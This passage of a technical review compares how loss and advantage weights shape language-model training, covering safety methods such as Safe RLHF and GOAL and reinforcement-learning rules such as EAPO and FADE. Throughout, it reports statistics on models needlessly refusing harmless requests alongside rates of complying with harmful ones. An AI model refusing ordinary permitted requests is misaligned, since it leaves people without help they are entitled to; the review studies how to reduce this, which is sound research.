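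No published study appears to isolate the effect of the sign weights in refusal training. Such a study would vary the ratio of w+ to w− while keeping the total weight on each kind of request fixed, and measure both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. Existing experiments vary a multiplier on harm, the weight on harmful examples, or the share of safety data.

Experiments that vary the share of safety examples are evidence about weights only if the examples come from the same pool at every ratio and the total amount of training stays the same. New safety examples add information about what is harmful, which a larger weight on existing examples can't do. Even with a fixed pool, changing the share and changing the weight can have different effects in deep networks, as they did in Byrd and Lipton's image classifiers.

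### Safe RLHF and its adaptive multiplier

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, gave harm a multiplier that changes during training. Annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also labelled each one safe or unsafe. From these judgements, the researchers trained a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C, whose score is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. The aim is to maximize the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. Writing ν for the multiplier, training repeats three steps:

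1. Sample responses and score them with R and C.
2. Raise ν if the average cost is above the limit, and lower it, though never below zero, if the average is under the limit.
3. Update the policy with PPO to increase R − ν · C.

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B and ran three rounds of training. From the second round on, they added prompts that exposed new weaknesses. The share of harmful responses on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Pairwise comparisons by human raters put the final model's Elo rating 364 points above Alpaca's for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness, equivalent to beating Alpaca about 89% and 80% of the time. The new prompts and preference data contributed to these gains, so the gains don't measure the effect of the multiplier alone.

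The more relevant test compared the adaptive multiplier with seven fixed values: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 judged each model's responses against Alpaca's. Values of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and values of 5 or more did the reverse. Values of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the adaptive method, so by this measure Safe RLHF improved the trade-off.

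The size of that improvement is uncertain. If ν settles at some value, a multiplier fixed at that value should favour the same policies, so the main advantage may be finding the value automatically. The fixed values tested were also far apart, with none between 2 and 5. The comparison measured needless refusal only indirectly, through judgements of helpfulness on prompts mostly from safety tests.

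A limit on average cost also doesn't limit the share of harmful responses, because very low cost scores on harmless responses can offset high scores on harmful ones. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that change this constraint. One requires the limit to hold with high confidence, and the other compares whole distributions of cost. The paper's own method leaves the model's parameters unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text.

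### A fixed penalty and a better cost model

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, went back to a fixed multiplier but applied it only when the average cost exceeds the limit d:

average R − ν · max(average C − d, 0)

A policy within the limit receives no penalty, so the best policy can exceed the limit only if it gains enough reward to offset the penalty. Its average cost can therefore exceed the limit by at most the range of possible rewards divided by ν. If rewards span 10 points and ν is 30, the maximum excess is 0.33, which is a weak guarantee because Pandit and colleagues' cost runs from 0 to 1.

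They also replaced the cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe. The next table separates the effects of the two changes, using human judgements of responses to prompts from their own evaluation set.

| Cost model | Multiplier | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's | Adaptive | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF's | Fixed, above the limit only | 70.3% | 63.0% |
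| New | Adaptive | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Fixed, above the limit only | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The fixed penalty did better than the adaptive multiplier with both cost models, which contradicts the earlier result favouring adaptation. But the two also differed in form and probably in size, and Pandit and colleagues chose the fixed penalty's value after trying several. Replacing the cost model alone improved safety more than replacing the penalty alone. A multiplier amplifies the cost model's errors as well as its correct scores, so a large ν is most useful when the cost model rarely scores harmless text as harmful.

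Pandit and colleagues may exaggerate how often the older cost model made that mistake. In their test, the model labelled 422 of 466 safe responses as unsafe and caught all 534 unsafe ones, for an overall accuracy of 58%. Dai and colleagues had reported accuracies of 85% to 96% for their cost models. A difference in the cut-off for labelling a response unsafe could explain much of this gap. If so, moving the cut-off would be an easier fix than training a new model.

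As expected, changing only the size of the penalty traded safety against helpfulness. With a multiplier between 3 and 10, many responses to adversarial prompts remained unsafe. At 30, all responses counted as safe, but many became much less helpful. On XSTest, human reviewers judged that the older method correctly answered 221 of the 250 harmless prompts and correctly refused 179 of the 200 harmful ones. The new method, which combines the new cost model and penalty, scored 225 and 191, reducing harmful compliance without increasing needless refusals.

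*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) used fixed weights for safety and for needless refusal when training a model that handles both images and text. In early experiments with nearly equal weights, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. The researchers then made the safety weight much larger. Classical theory predicts a stable compromise at any ratio, so the swings probably came from the training dynamics.

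### Lowering the weight on harmful examples

In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) report the experiment closest to a clean test of a class weight. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 200 harmful prompts with refusals, 200 ordinary prompts with helpful answers, and 100 alarming but harmless prompts with helpful answers. They then reduced the loss weight on the harmful prompts from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5, changing nothing else. The model is trained to imitate every response, so the experiment has no negative signal.

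The table gives their scores as error rates. The needless refusal rate is an average over five tests, and the next column covers the two tests from sources not used in training. The last two columns show the rate of harmful compliance on the 100 prompts in JailbreakBench and on a collection of 516 others.

| Training | Needless refusals | On unfamiliar tests | Harmful compliance, 100 prompts | Harmful compliance, 516 prompts |
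|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1% | 26.0% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Weight 1 | 14.5% | 9.8% | 4% | 2.1% |
| Weight 0.75 | 13.1% | 7.3% | 9% | 6.4% |
| Weight 0.5 | 12.5% | 6.4% | 14% | 12.2% |
| Gradient projection | 12.6% | 8.5% | 5% | 1.9% |
| GOAL | 9.1% | 6.4% | 4% | 1.4% |

Halving the weight moved the model along its curve to a worse tradeoff. Using the worked example's base rate and relative harm for each error, the model would make about 205 fewer needless refusals per 10,000 requests but give 10 more harmful answers, which count as much as 500 needless refusals. In practice, the reduction in needless refusals would be even smaller, because models refuse ordinary requests less often than the requests in these tests.

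The size of the change also differs from the simple classifier's prediction. With 200 harmful examples out of 500, weights of 1 and 0.5 imply cost ratios of 66 and 33 at a 1% base rate. For the classifier with an ROC-AUC of 0.983, lowering the ratio from 66 to 33 would increase harmful compliance by about half and cut needless refusals by about 40%. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, harmful compliance more than tripled and needless refusals fell by only a seventh. This shows that developers can't use a cost ratio alone to predict how many refusals they will get. It doesn't refute the threshold formula, because the bell curves are an assumption.

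Chen and colleagues' own method, GOAL, is based on the observation that refusals resemble one another. The gradients of harmful examples therefore point in similar directions and add up, which also makes the model more likely to refuse alarming but harmless prompts. GOAL finds the ten main directions of these gradients and removes them from the updates on the alarming but harmless prompts. It also adds a loss that separates the model's internal representations of the two kinds of prompt. Removing the directions without the added loss gave nearly the same average rate of needless refusal as halving the weight, with far less harmful compliance. The choice of directions matters, since removing random ones instead raised needless refusals to 18.9%.

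GOAL improved the curve, and its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning held across five random seeds. But on the newer Qwen3-8B, ordinary fine-tuning already did well, and GOAL reduced needless refusals by only 0.2 to 2.3 points, depending on the test.

Reweighting isn't enough to avoid both errors, possibly because much of the information needed to do so is harder to read near the model's output than midway through the network. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, a simple classifier using the model's internal state separated harmful prompts from alarming but harmless ones with an ROC-AUC of 0.858 at layer 13, but only 0.678 at layer 29. Reweighting changes how the model acts on this information but doesn't necessarily make it more accessible.

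### Changing the share of safety data

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) varied the share of harmful prompts in reinforcement learning, setting it to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the 2,000 prompts in each run. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO, using a safety reward for harmful prompts and a helpfulness reward for the others. Their recipe, TARS, has the model reason before it answers. They repeated the experiment with supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning without reasoning.

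This design comes close to a test of weights, because the total was fixed and the prompts came from the same sources. It tests the weight on whole prompts, since the ratio of positive to negative signals within each prompt stayed the same. Raising the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90% multiplies their odds by 81, which is equivalent to raising the cost ratio from 11 to 891 at a 1% base rate.

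With reinforcement learning, training on a larger share of harmful prompts made models safer, but they also refused more of XSTest's harmless prompts. Models that reasoned had a better trade-off between safety and needless refusals than those that didn't. Adding alarming but harmless prompts from OR-Bench to the training data reduced needless refusals without making models less safe. XSTest's prompts differ from those in OR-Bench, so the benefit carried over to somewhat unfamiliar requests.

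Changing the share of harmful prompts had little effect on supervised fine-tuning or DPO. Kim and colleagues found that fine-tuning overfitted the training prompts, which would be consistent with weights losing their effect once a network fits its data. The content of the examples may also explain the result. Fine-tuning trained the model to imitate answers from DeepSeek-R1, and if some of its answers to harmful prompts were unsafe, adding more of them wouldn't reliably teach refusal. In DPO, likelihood displacement could have made refusals less likely, offsetting some of the benefit of adding harmful prompts.

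Developers often mix a little safety data into supervised fine-tuning for particular tasks to preserve earlier training. They choose the share partly by convention. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) cites earlier work in which up to 5% was enough and larger shares caused exaggerated caution, while *FalseReject* (2025) took a 90:10 ratio of ordinary to safety data from a previous study. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that adding more safety data produced smaller and smaller safety gains, while needless refusals on XSTest kept rising. A small set chosen to cover different kinds of harm and behaviour did better.

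Adding safety data doesn't always make a model safer. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety data while fine-tuning three models on school mathematics. Safer models generally refused more of XSTest's harmless prompts. With one safety dataset, a few examples sharply reduced compliance with harmful requests, but adding more sometimes increased it again. *DataRx* suggests that the model overfitted to the kinds of harm in the examples. A weight that only moved the threshold for refusing wouldn't have this effect, so results like this one aren't good evidence about weights.

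Harmless examples matter as much as harmful ones in safety training. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared safety training with and without ordinary data. Models trained without it complied with only 1.3% to 2.0% of harmful prompts but needlessly refused up to 54.7% of harmless ones. Adding it raised harmful compliance to between 4.0% and 7.3% but made needless refusals much rarer. This mostly exchanges one kind of error for the other, though the exchange is probably worthwhile.

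*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that harmless examples matched to the phrases that had come to trigger refusals gave a better overall balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones than generic harmless data did. In one test with matched examples, compliance with harmful requests still fell from 84.6% to 9.7%. When the examples resembled the triggers less closely, the model became safer but refused more harmless requests. A developer who reports only the ratio of safety data to ordinary data therefore leaves out much of what determines the result.

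### Rewarding something better than a refusal

The wording of refusals also affects how often models refuse harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models to respond to harmful prompts with a refusal statement, an explanation of why the request is a problem, or both. Training on explanations alone led to the fewest needless refusals with safety sets ranging from 256 to 2,048 examples. This result fits Chen and colleagues' account, since explanations vary with the request instead of repeating as refusal statements do.

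OpenAI made a larger change for GPT-5. As Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain, earlier OpenAI models learned either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to want. This works poorly for questions about biology or computer security that have both legitimate and harmful uses. The newer training judges the response instead. One model scores its safety s from 0 to 1, another scores its helpfulness h from 0 to 1, and the reward is

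h · s

Suppose a detailed answer has h = 1 and s = 0.2, a general overview has h = 0.6 and s = 1, and a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1. Their rewards are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, so training favours the overview. A refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives can also score well for helpfulness.

Yuan and colleagues tested this with two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The new training made responses to dual-use prompts safer, left safety about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones, and made the safe responses more helpful, which improved the trade-off between safety and helpfulness. But the helpfulness scores leave out unsafe responses, so the two models' averages cover somewhat different sets of responses. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of multiplying the safety and helpfulness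 rewards from that of the new kinds of response.

The product has no adjustable weight for a severe violation. Suppose a detailed answer has probability q of receiving s = 0 and otherwise earns 1, while the overview earns 0.6. The detailed answer then has the higher expected reward whenever q is below 40%. The overview would have to earn 0.98 to lower that threshold to the 2% in the worked example. The lack of an adjustable weight matters less if the model can predict how the safety grader will judge its own text, which is easier than guessing a stranger's intentions.

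Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that reasoning often just confirms a decision to refuse that the model has already made. They gave the reasoning and the final answer separate rewards, so that the model would consider harmful readings of a request but still answer safely. When both rewards applied to every token, the reasoning grew steadily more harmful and answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. They solved this by applying each reward only to its own part of the response. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model had a better trade-off than TARS at the same size, without a sweep over the weights of the two rewards.

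## Weights that change during training, compared with fixed weights

The best balance between w+ and w− can shift as a model improves, so many recent methods recompute the weights during training. GRPO already does this in a small way, because its advantages depend on each prompt's current solve rate. Newer rules also use the model's entropy, its average accuracy or its confidence in particular mistakes. Where researchers tested fixed weights thoroughly, the best fixed setting usually did about as well as the adaptive rule. There is stronger evidence that adaptive rules protect developers from a poor choice of weight.

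### The older record

Focal loss, which Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues introduced for object detection in 2017, is the best-known adaptive weight in classification. If s is the probability that the model gives to the correct class, the loss is

−(1 − s)^γ · log s

With γ = 0, focal loss is ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 2, an easy example at s = 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss, while a hard one at s = 0.1 keeps 81%. Suppose a set of images has 100,000 of these easy examples, all background patches, and 100 of the hard ones, all patches that contain objects. Under cross-entropy, the easy patches have a total loss of about 10,500 and the hard ones 230. Under focal loss, the totals are about 105 and 187, so the hard patches have more influence than the easy ones.

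Focal loss also pulls predicted probabilities toward 0.5. For an event that happens 90% of the time, the prediction that minimizes the expected loss with γ = 2 is about 0.69. One can still recover the true probability from the prediction, but not by dividing the odds by a constant. Deep networks tend to be overconfident, so this distortion can help. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) found in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* that classifiers trained with focal loss were better calibrated than ones trained with cross-entropy.

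Mengye Ren and colleagues (2018) learned the weights from data in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*. They set aside a small validation set with reliable labels. At each training step, they estimated whether more weight on a training example would lower the validation loss, and gave the example no weight if it would not. This protects against wrong labels, which focal loss tends to emphasize. But it takes about three times as long as ordinary training, so a developer could try three fixed weights with the same compute.

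Research on multi-task learning shows why it matters to compare changing weights with fixed ones. A network that learns several tasks has a separate loss for each, and researchers have proposed many ways of rebalancing these losses during training. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that simply adding the losses, with ordinary regularization, matched or beat the more elaborate methods. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) found no improvement over well-tuned fixed weights.

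A fair test of an adaptive rule compares it with fixed weights that have been tuned equally. It also repeats each training run with several random seeds and gives every method the same total compute, including compute for tuning.

### Scaling the positive weight by entropy

*EAPO* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful sweep of fixed weights. The Baidu team trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions in Chinese. These questions have no single correct answer, so the reward combined correct formatting, word overlap with a reference answer, a relevance score and a language model's rating of the reasoning. The team sampled four rollouts per prompt and counted those at or above the group's mean reward as positive and the rest as negative. It then multiplied their GRPO advantages by w+ and w−, respectively.

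The researchers held one weight at 1 and set the other to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 1 or 5. The table gives the average of four scores: word overlap and relevance, each measured for a single answer and for the best of eight.

| w+ | w− | Urology questions | General medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.662 | 0.521 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.627 | 0.517 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.661 | 0.518 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.672 | 0.508 |
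| 1 | 5 | 0.669 | 0.513 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.648 | 0.508 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.649 | 0.490 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.618 | 0.495 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.598 | 0.467 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.635 | 0.480 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.635 | 0.457 |
| EAPO | 1 | 0.664 | 0.516 |

On the urology questions, the best ratio of positive to negative weight was 1:5, and the two settings with that ratio scored almost the same. Zeng and colleagues suggest that negative examples carry less useful signal and need about five times the weight to compensate. Favouring negatives also worked better on the general medical questions, but the 1:5 ratio did not stand out there, and negative-only training scored highest.

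EAPO keeps w− at 1 and recomputes the positive weight at each step:

w+ = 0.2 · (current entropy / initial entropy)

with limits of 0 and 2. If entropy falls to half its initial value, w+ drops to 0.1, which slows the concentration on a few answers. If entropy doubles, w+ rises to 0.4. Entropy stayed steadier under this rule than under equal weights, where it collapsed, or under a fixed w+ of 0.2, where it kept growing.

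The steadier entropy did not produce better answers than the best fixed weight. On the urology questions, the best fixed w+ was 0.2, which is also EAPO's starting value. Keeping it fixed scored 0.672, against EAPO's 0.664. On the general questions, negative-only training and two of the fixed settings scored slightly higher than EAPO. The paper's main comparison shows EAPO ahead because the only unequal fixed weight it includes is w+ = 0.1. All these gaps are small, and a difference of 0.007 may be noise, because Zeng and colleagues report urology scores of 0.655 for GRPO and 0.648 for w+ = w− = 1, although the two settings appear to be identical.

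EAPO's clearer advantage is that its results depend less on the initial weight. Varying the fixed w+ between 0.05 and 0.2 changed the word-overlap score on urology questions by up to 0.074, while varying EAPO's starting value over the same range changed it by only 0.011. On the general questions, relevance varied by 0.054 with fixed weights and 0.008 with EAPO. A developer who can do only one training run could therefore reasonably prefer EAPO. It also beat a fixed w+ of 0.1 on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by 0.675 to 0.668, but the researchers did not sweep other fixed weights on that model.

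The table has no scores from a language model judge, because Zeng and colleagues do not report them for EAPO or for the unequal fixed weights. In an earlier test on the general medical questions, positive-only training scored 0.783 with such a judge, GRPO 0.649 and negative-only training 0.544, nearly the reverse of their ranking on word overlap and relevance. The judge's instructions assign 30% of the marks to medical accuracy and 25% to clinical safety. The apparent benefit of favouring negatives might therefore disappear on the measure that matters most to patients.

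### Separating sign from difficulty

Many weighting rules change the balance between right and wrong answers and the emphasis on hard prompts at the same time. Decugis and colleagues, mostly at Meta, tried to separate the two by writing the advantage as

c(p) · (r − b)

The factor c(p) sets how much a prompt with solve rate p counts, while the baseline b divides the weight between correct and wrong answers. Starting from Dr. GRPO, they varied one at a time:

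- For the sign, they divided the advantages of wrong answers by δ. With δ = 0.5, every wrong answer counts twice as much as before.
- For difficulty, they multiplied all of a prompt's advantages by (1 − p)^(α − 1). The total weight on its correct answers is then proportional to p(1 − p)^α, which is largest at p = 1/(1 + α). Dr. GRPO has α = 1 and concentrates on prompts with a 50% solve rate, while α = 2 moves the focus to 33%.

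Dividing by δ to give failures extra weight also favours easy prompts, because it multiplies a prompt's expected push toward a higher solve rate by (1 − p) + p/δ, where p is the prompt's current solve rate. With δ = 0.5, this factor is 1.9 for a prompt with a 90% solve rate and 1.1 for one with a 10% solve rate.

The difficulty setting mainly affected how much repeated attempts helped. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, making ten times as many attempts cuts the share of unsolved problems to 41% of its previous value, according to the base model's fitted curve. After Dr. GRPO the figure was 46%, so extra attempts helped less. Training with α = 2 left it at 41%. Most training prompts had solve rates below 50%, and Dr. GRPO improved the easier ones among them fastest. On LiveCodeBench, weights that focused on solve rates between 25% and 40% gave the best pass@100.

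### How Adam raises tokens that the model never sampled

Entropy rose with more weight on wrong answers and fell with more weight on correct ones. The ratio of the two weights can't change the direction of the expected update on fresh rollouts, so Decugis and colleagues looked to the optimizer for the cause of the entropy changes.

A model like Qwen2.5 has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, most of which never appear in a given batch. As in the squeezing effect, lowering a sampled token's probability raises the logit of every other token in proportion to that other token's probability, and raising it lowers them. If two of eight rollouts are correct, Dr. GRPO's advantages sum to 2 · 0.75 − 6 · 0.25 = 0, and the effects on other tokens roughly cancel. With δ = 0.5, the sum is 2 · 0.75 − 6 · 0.5 = −1.5, so the net effect is to raise the logits of tokens the model never sampled.

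With plain gradient descent, this push would be negligible for a very unlikely token, and the large update when the model occasionally sampled that token would offset the many small ones on average. Adam breaks this balance because it divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. A tiny but consistent push becomes a step of normal size, while a rare large push has little more effect than a small one. Thousands of unlikely tokens therefore become more likely together, whether or not they help solve the problem. Extra weight on correct answers instead lowers the probability of the unlikely tokens.

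Measurements of the trained models fit this account. In the 7B runs that favoured failures, 88–97% of the total change in parameters was in the output layer, which converts the model's internal state into token scores. With balanced signs, the share was below 10%. In the biased runs, more than 99.9% of the vocabulary had the same sign along the main direction of change. The proof covers only a simplified form of Adam and a single layer, so it predicts whether entropy rises or falls but not by how much.

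Decugis and colleagues used fixed values of δ between 0.3 and 0.5 for the 7B model but 0.8, much closer to balance, for the 32B model. They argue that a small model's correct answers follow a few brittle patterns, so reinforcing them soon makes the model repeat itself, and that extra weight on failures counteracts this. On this account, a larger model's correct answers should be more varied and need less correction. They found that correct answers were 2.4 to 4.4 times as similar to one another internally as wrong ones, but they do not report how this similarity differs between the two model sizes. The 7B and 32B runs also differed in their training problems, response lengths and number of rollouts. A fixed bias was not clearly good even for the 7B model, which solved fewer problems on the newer version of LiveCodeBench with δ = 0.5 than with Dr. GRPO.

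### The FADE schedule

Decugis and colleagues' own method, FADE, applies the failure bias only when entropy is low. It tracks the average solve rate P and the entropy H across recent batches, and sets

α = (1 − P)/P

δ = 1 + H − H*, limited to between 0.3 and 1

where H* is a target entropy, usually about half the initial value. At an average solve rate of 20%, α is 4 and training concentrates on prompts that the model solves 20% of the time. At 50%, α is 1, as in Dr. GRPO. If the target is 1.0 and entropy has dropped to 0.6, δ is 0.6 and wrong answers count 1.67 times as much. Above the target, the signs stay balanced. Unlike EAPO, FADE never gives correct answers extra weight to bring entropy down.

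The table compares FADE with fixed settings on two versions of LiveCodeBench. The "squared" rule is a fixed formula that gives correct answers an advantage of (1 − p)² and wrong answers −p².

| Weights | 7B, v6, pass@1 | 7B, v6, pass@100 | 7B, v5, pass@1 | 7B, v5, pass@100 | 32B, v6, pass@1 | 32B, v6, pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 37.4 | 62.5 | 52.6 | 80.6 | 62.0 | 83.7 |
| δ = 0.5 | 35.7 | 60.5 | 53.4 | 79.6 | – | – |
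| α = 2 | 40.3 | 66.0 | 56.3 | 82.1 | 61.2 | 82.9 |
| Squared | 40.0 | 64.9 | 56.1 | 81.5 | 62.8 | 83.3 |
| FADE | 40.7 | 68.2 | 56.1 | 82.0 | 63.1 | 85.3 |

FADE has the best score in every v6 column, and its lead is largest at 100 attempts. On v5, which has almost twice as many problems, the fixed setting α = 2 matched FADE with the 7B model. FADE reached that level in 30,000 training steps instead of 50,000, but the squared rule came close in 20,000.

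The squared rule also did much better than FADE on mathematics with the 32B model, whose reinforcement learning covered only programming. At pass@1, it scored 70.3% on AIME 2024 and 58.7% on AIME 2025, while FADE scored 64.6% and 52.7%. The squared rule does not use entropy, but it gives more weight to correct answers on hard prompts and to wrong answers on easy ones, so its overall balance shifts toward failures as the model improves. A fixed formula based on the solve rate can therefore provide some of the adaptation that FADE gets from its schedule.

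One ablation supports adjusting the weights to the model's current state. Decugis and colleagues replaced FADE's two signals with smooth curves fitted to the values of α and δ from an earlier FADE run. The curves followed roughly the same path but gave lower pass@10 and pass@100. On these curves, α fell only from 2.00 to 1.92 and δ from 1.00 to 0.80. If the fit is accurate, FADE's difficulty weight stayed close to the fixed α = 2 throughout, and most of the adaptation was in the weighting by sign. A run with α fixed at 2 and δ fixed near 0.9 would test this, but they don't report one.

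FADE's target entropy also needs tuning. For the 7B model, raising it from 0.5 to 1.3 improved pass@1 on AIME 2025 from 27.8% to 31.3%. The higher target concentrated the parameter changes in the output layer, as in the runs with a constant failure bias.

### Whether entropy is the right signal

EAPO and FADE both treat low entropy as a warning, but higher entropy isn't always useful. Gu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR*, studied this by giving correct and wrong answers the advantages

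((1 − p)/p)^a for correct answers

−(p/(1 − p))^b for wrong answers

GRPO uses a = b = 0.5, while setting both to 0 gives every answer an advantage of +1 or −1. Raising a shifts positive weight from easy prompts to hard ones, which kept entropy higher. Raising b shifts negative weight from hard prompts to easy ones, which lowered entropy. Each change improved accuracy when made alone, despite their opposite effects on entropy, so Gu and colleagues distinguish useful entropy, which is spread over different correct solutions, from entropy that comes from failed attempts.

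They also raised entropy directly by adding an entropy bonus to the training objective. This helped less than raising a and hardly changed the share of prompts on which every rollout failed. Decugis and colleagues likewise found that runs with higher entropy tended to produce less varied output. A rule that keeps entropy near a target can prevent collapse, but it doesn't ensure the model explores better solutions.

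Gu and colleagues' method, AsymGRPO, uses separately chosen values of a and b that stay fixed during training. (Decugis and colleagues use the same name for their δ rule.) The best pair for Qwen3-4B was a = 0.9 and b = 0.4. With these values, on a prompt with a 20% solve rate, a correct answer has an advantage of 3.5 instead of GRPO's 2, and a wrong answer has −0.57 instead of −0.5. At an 80% solve rate, a correct answer has 0.29 instead of 0.5, and a wrong answer has −1.7 instead of −2.

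AsymGRPO averaged 59.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 56.5% for GRPO, 57.5% for GRPO with an entropy bonus, and 58.8% for GRPO with a looser clipping limit for tokens whose probability is rising. Requiring a and b to be equal gave 57.1%. On two other models, the gain over GRPO was about 2 points. But changing b from 0.4 to 0.5 lowered the average for Qwen3-4B to 56.6%, so either the method is very sensitive to b or much of the difference is noise. Choosing the best of many pairs by benchmark score also makes the chosen pair look better than it is. Gu and colleagues leave schedules for a and b to future work.

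### More weight or less for confident mistakes

Another way to adapt weights is to look at how confident the model is in each mistake. Two methods do this in opposite ways. ACE, from Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, increases the penalty on wrong answers that training has made more likely. If c is the log-ratio to the reference model that KTO also uses, ACE multiplies a wrong answer's advantage by

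1 + log(1 + exp(c))

This factor is 3.13 at c = 2, 1.69 at c = 0 and 1.05 at c = −3. Correct answers keep their usual advantage. Xu and colleagues had found that ordinary GRPO makes some wrong answers much more probable than under the reference model, which lowers the probability of better answers.

The ACE results come from five training runs per model. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, ACE raised pass@32 over GRPO from 91.3% to 94.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 88.6% to 91.1% for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 79.3% to 81.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The 95% confidence intervals were within 0.9 points. Pass@1 rose by about 1 point, which is within the noise for each model. Llama had reached 84.8% at pass@32 before this training, so ACE reduced its loss of coverage but did not eliminate it.

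These gains may come mostly from a larger constant penalty. In practice, ACE divides c by the number of tokens in the answer. Suppose an answer of 500 tokens has become about 500 million times as probable. Its total log-ratio is 20, but its average per token is 0.04, which gives a factor of 1.71. For an answer that has become 500 million times less probable, the factor is 1.67. With averages this small, ACE would multiply nearly every wrong answer's advantage by about 1.7. By Decugis and colleagues' account, that alone would make unlikely tokens more probable and slow the fall in entropy, as happened in the ACE runs. Xu and colleagues' main comparisons include GRPO and DAPO but no fixed penalty of 1.7. They also tested ACE without the constant part, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept 1.8 points of its 3.0-point gain, so the selective part may matter too. But if per-token averages are as small as in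 this example, the selective part would hardly change the updates.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, reduce the weight on confident mistakes instead. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly, yet earlier work had found that it rarely corrects them. If s = σ(β · m) is the model's implied probability that the preferred response is better, FocalPO replaces DPO's loss of −log s with

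−s^γ · log s

FocalPO's factor shrinks the loss on hard examples, whereas focal loss shrinks it on easy ones. The effect is mild at the recommended γ of 0.05. Working out the gradient shows that a pair with s = 0.9 keeps 99% of its DPO weight, one with s = 0.1 keeps 79%, and one with s = 0.001 keeps 46%. Pairs with s near 0.1 get the largest weight, so FocalPO still emphasizes wrongly ranked pairs over correctly ranked ones, except in extreme cases.

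FocalPO scored higher than DPO on two chat benchmarks. For Llama-3-Instruct-8B, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for answer length, was 54.7%, compared with 48.2% for DPO and 53.7% for SimPO, a DPO variant with a fixed target margin. On Arena-Hard, FocalPO scored 34.6%, DPO 33.1% and SimPO 33.8%, differences too small to separate the methods with 500 prompts. Results for Mistral-7B were similar, though the length-corrected gain over DPO was only about 2 points.

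It isn't clear that the new weights caused these gains. The Mistral runs had β = 0.01, so a pair reaches s = 0.1 only when its margin is about −220. Every pair starts at s = 0.5, and most pairs probably stayed close enough to that value for FocalPO to treat them nearly alike. Liu and colleagues also tested the original focal factor, (1 − s)^γ, which did worse than DPO. But that test used γ = 1, a far stronger change than γ = 0.05 in the other direction.

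The opposite approaches of ACE and FocalPO may both be reasonable, because their labels differ in reliability. A program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem is rarely mistaken, so a confident error deserves correction. A preference label is often a matter of taste or wrong, so strong disagreement between the model and the label is a reason to doubt the label. KTO and PORT reduce the weight on such examples for the same reason.

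### How fair the comparisons were

The table applies the three requirements to each method. The last column shows whether the researchers measured calibration or safety.

| Method | Tuned fixed weights | Repeated training runs | Extra compute per run | Calibration or safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAPO | Yes; the best did slightly better | None reported | Negligible | No judge score for EAPO |
| FADE | Several, with mixed results, but no fixed pair of α and δ | None; error bars come from resampling answers | Negligible | Neither |
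| AsymGRPO (a and b) | The method is itself a tuned fixed formula | Scores average several answers per question | Negligible, after a grid search | Neither |
| ACE | None in the main comparisons | Five | Negligible | Neither |
| FocalPO | Plain DPO and variants, but no sweep of fixed pair weights | None reported | Negligible | A truthfulness test only |

No method meets all the requirements. The compute requirement is the easiest to meet, because training already produces the entropies, solve rates and log-probabilities that these rules use. Tuning is harder to equalize, because an adaptive rule has its own settings to tune.

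Earlier adaptive methods had similar gaps in their evidence. Safe RLHF compared its harm multiplier only with widely spaced fixed values, and TIAR's bonus for abstaining was tested with one run per method. The group-robust prompt weights were not compared with tuned fixed weights. A3PO's decaying multiplier beat a constant one, but on the same benchmarks used to choose checkpoints.

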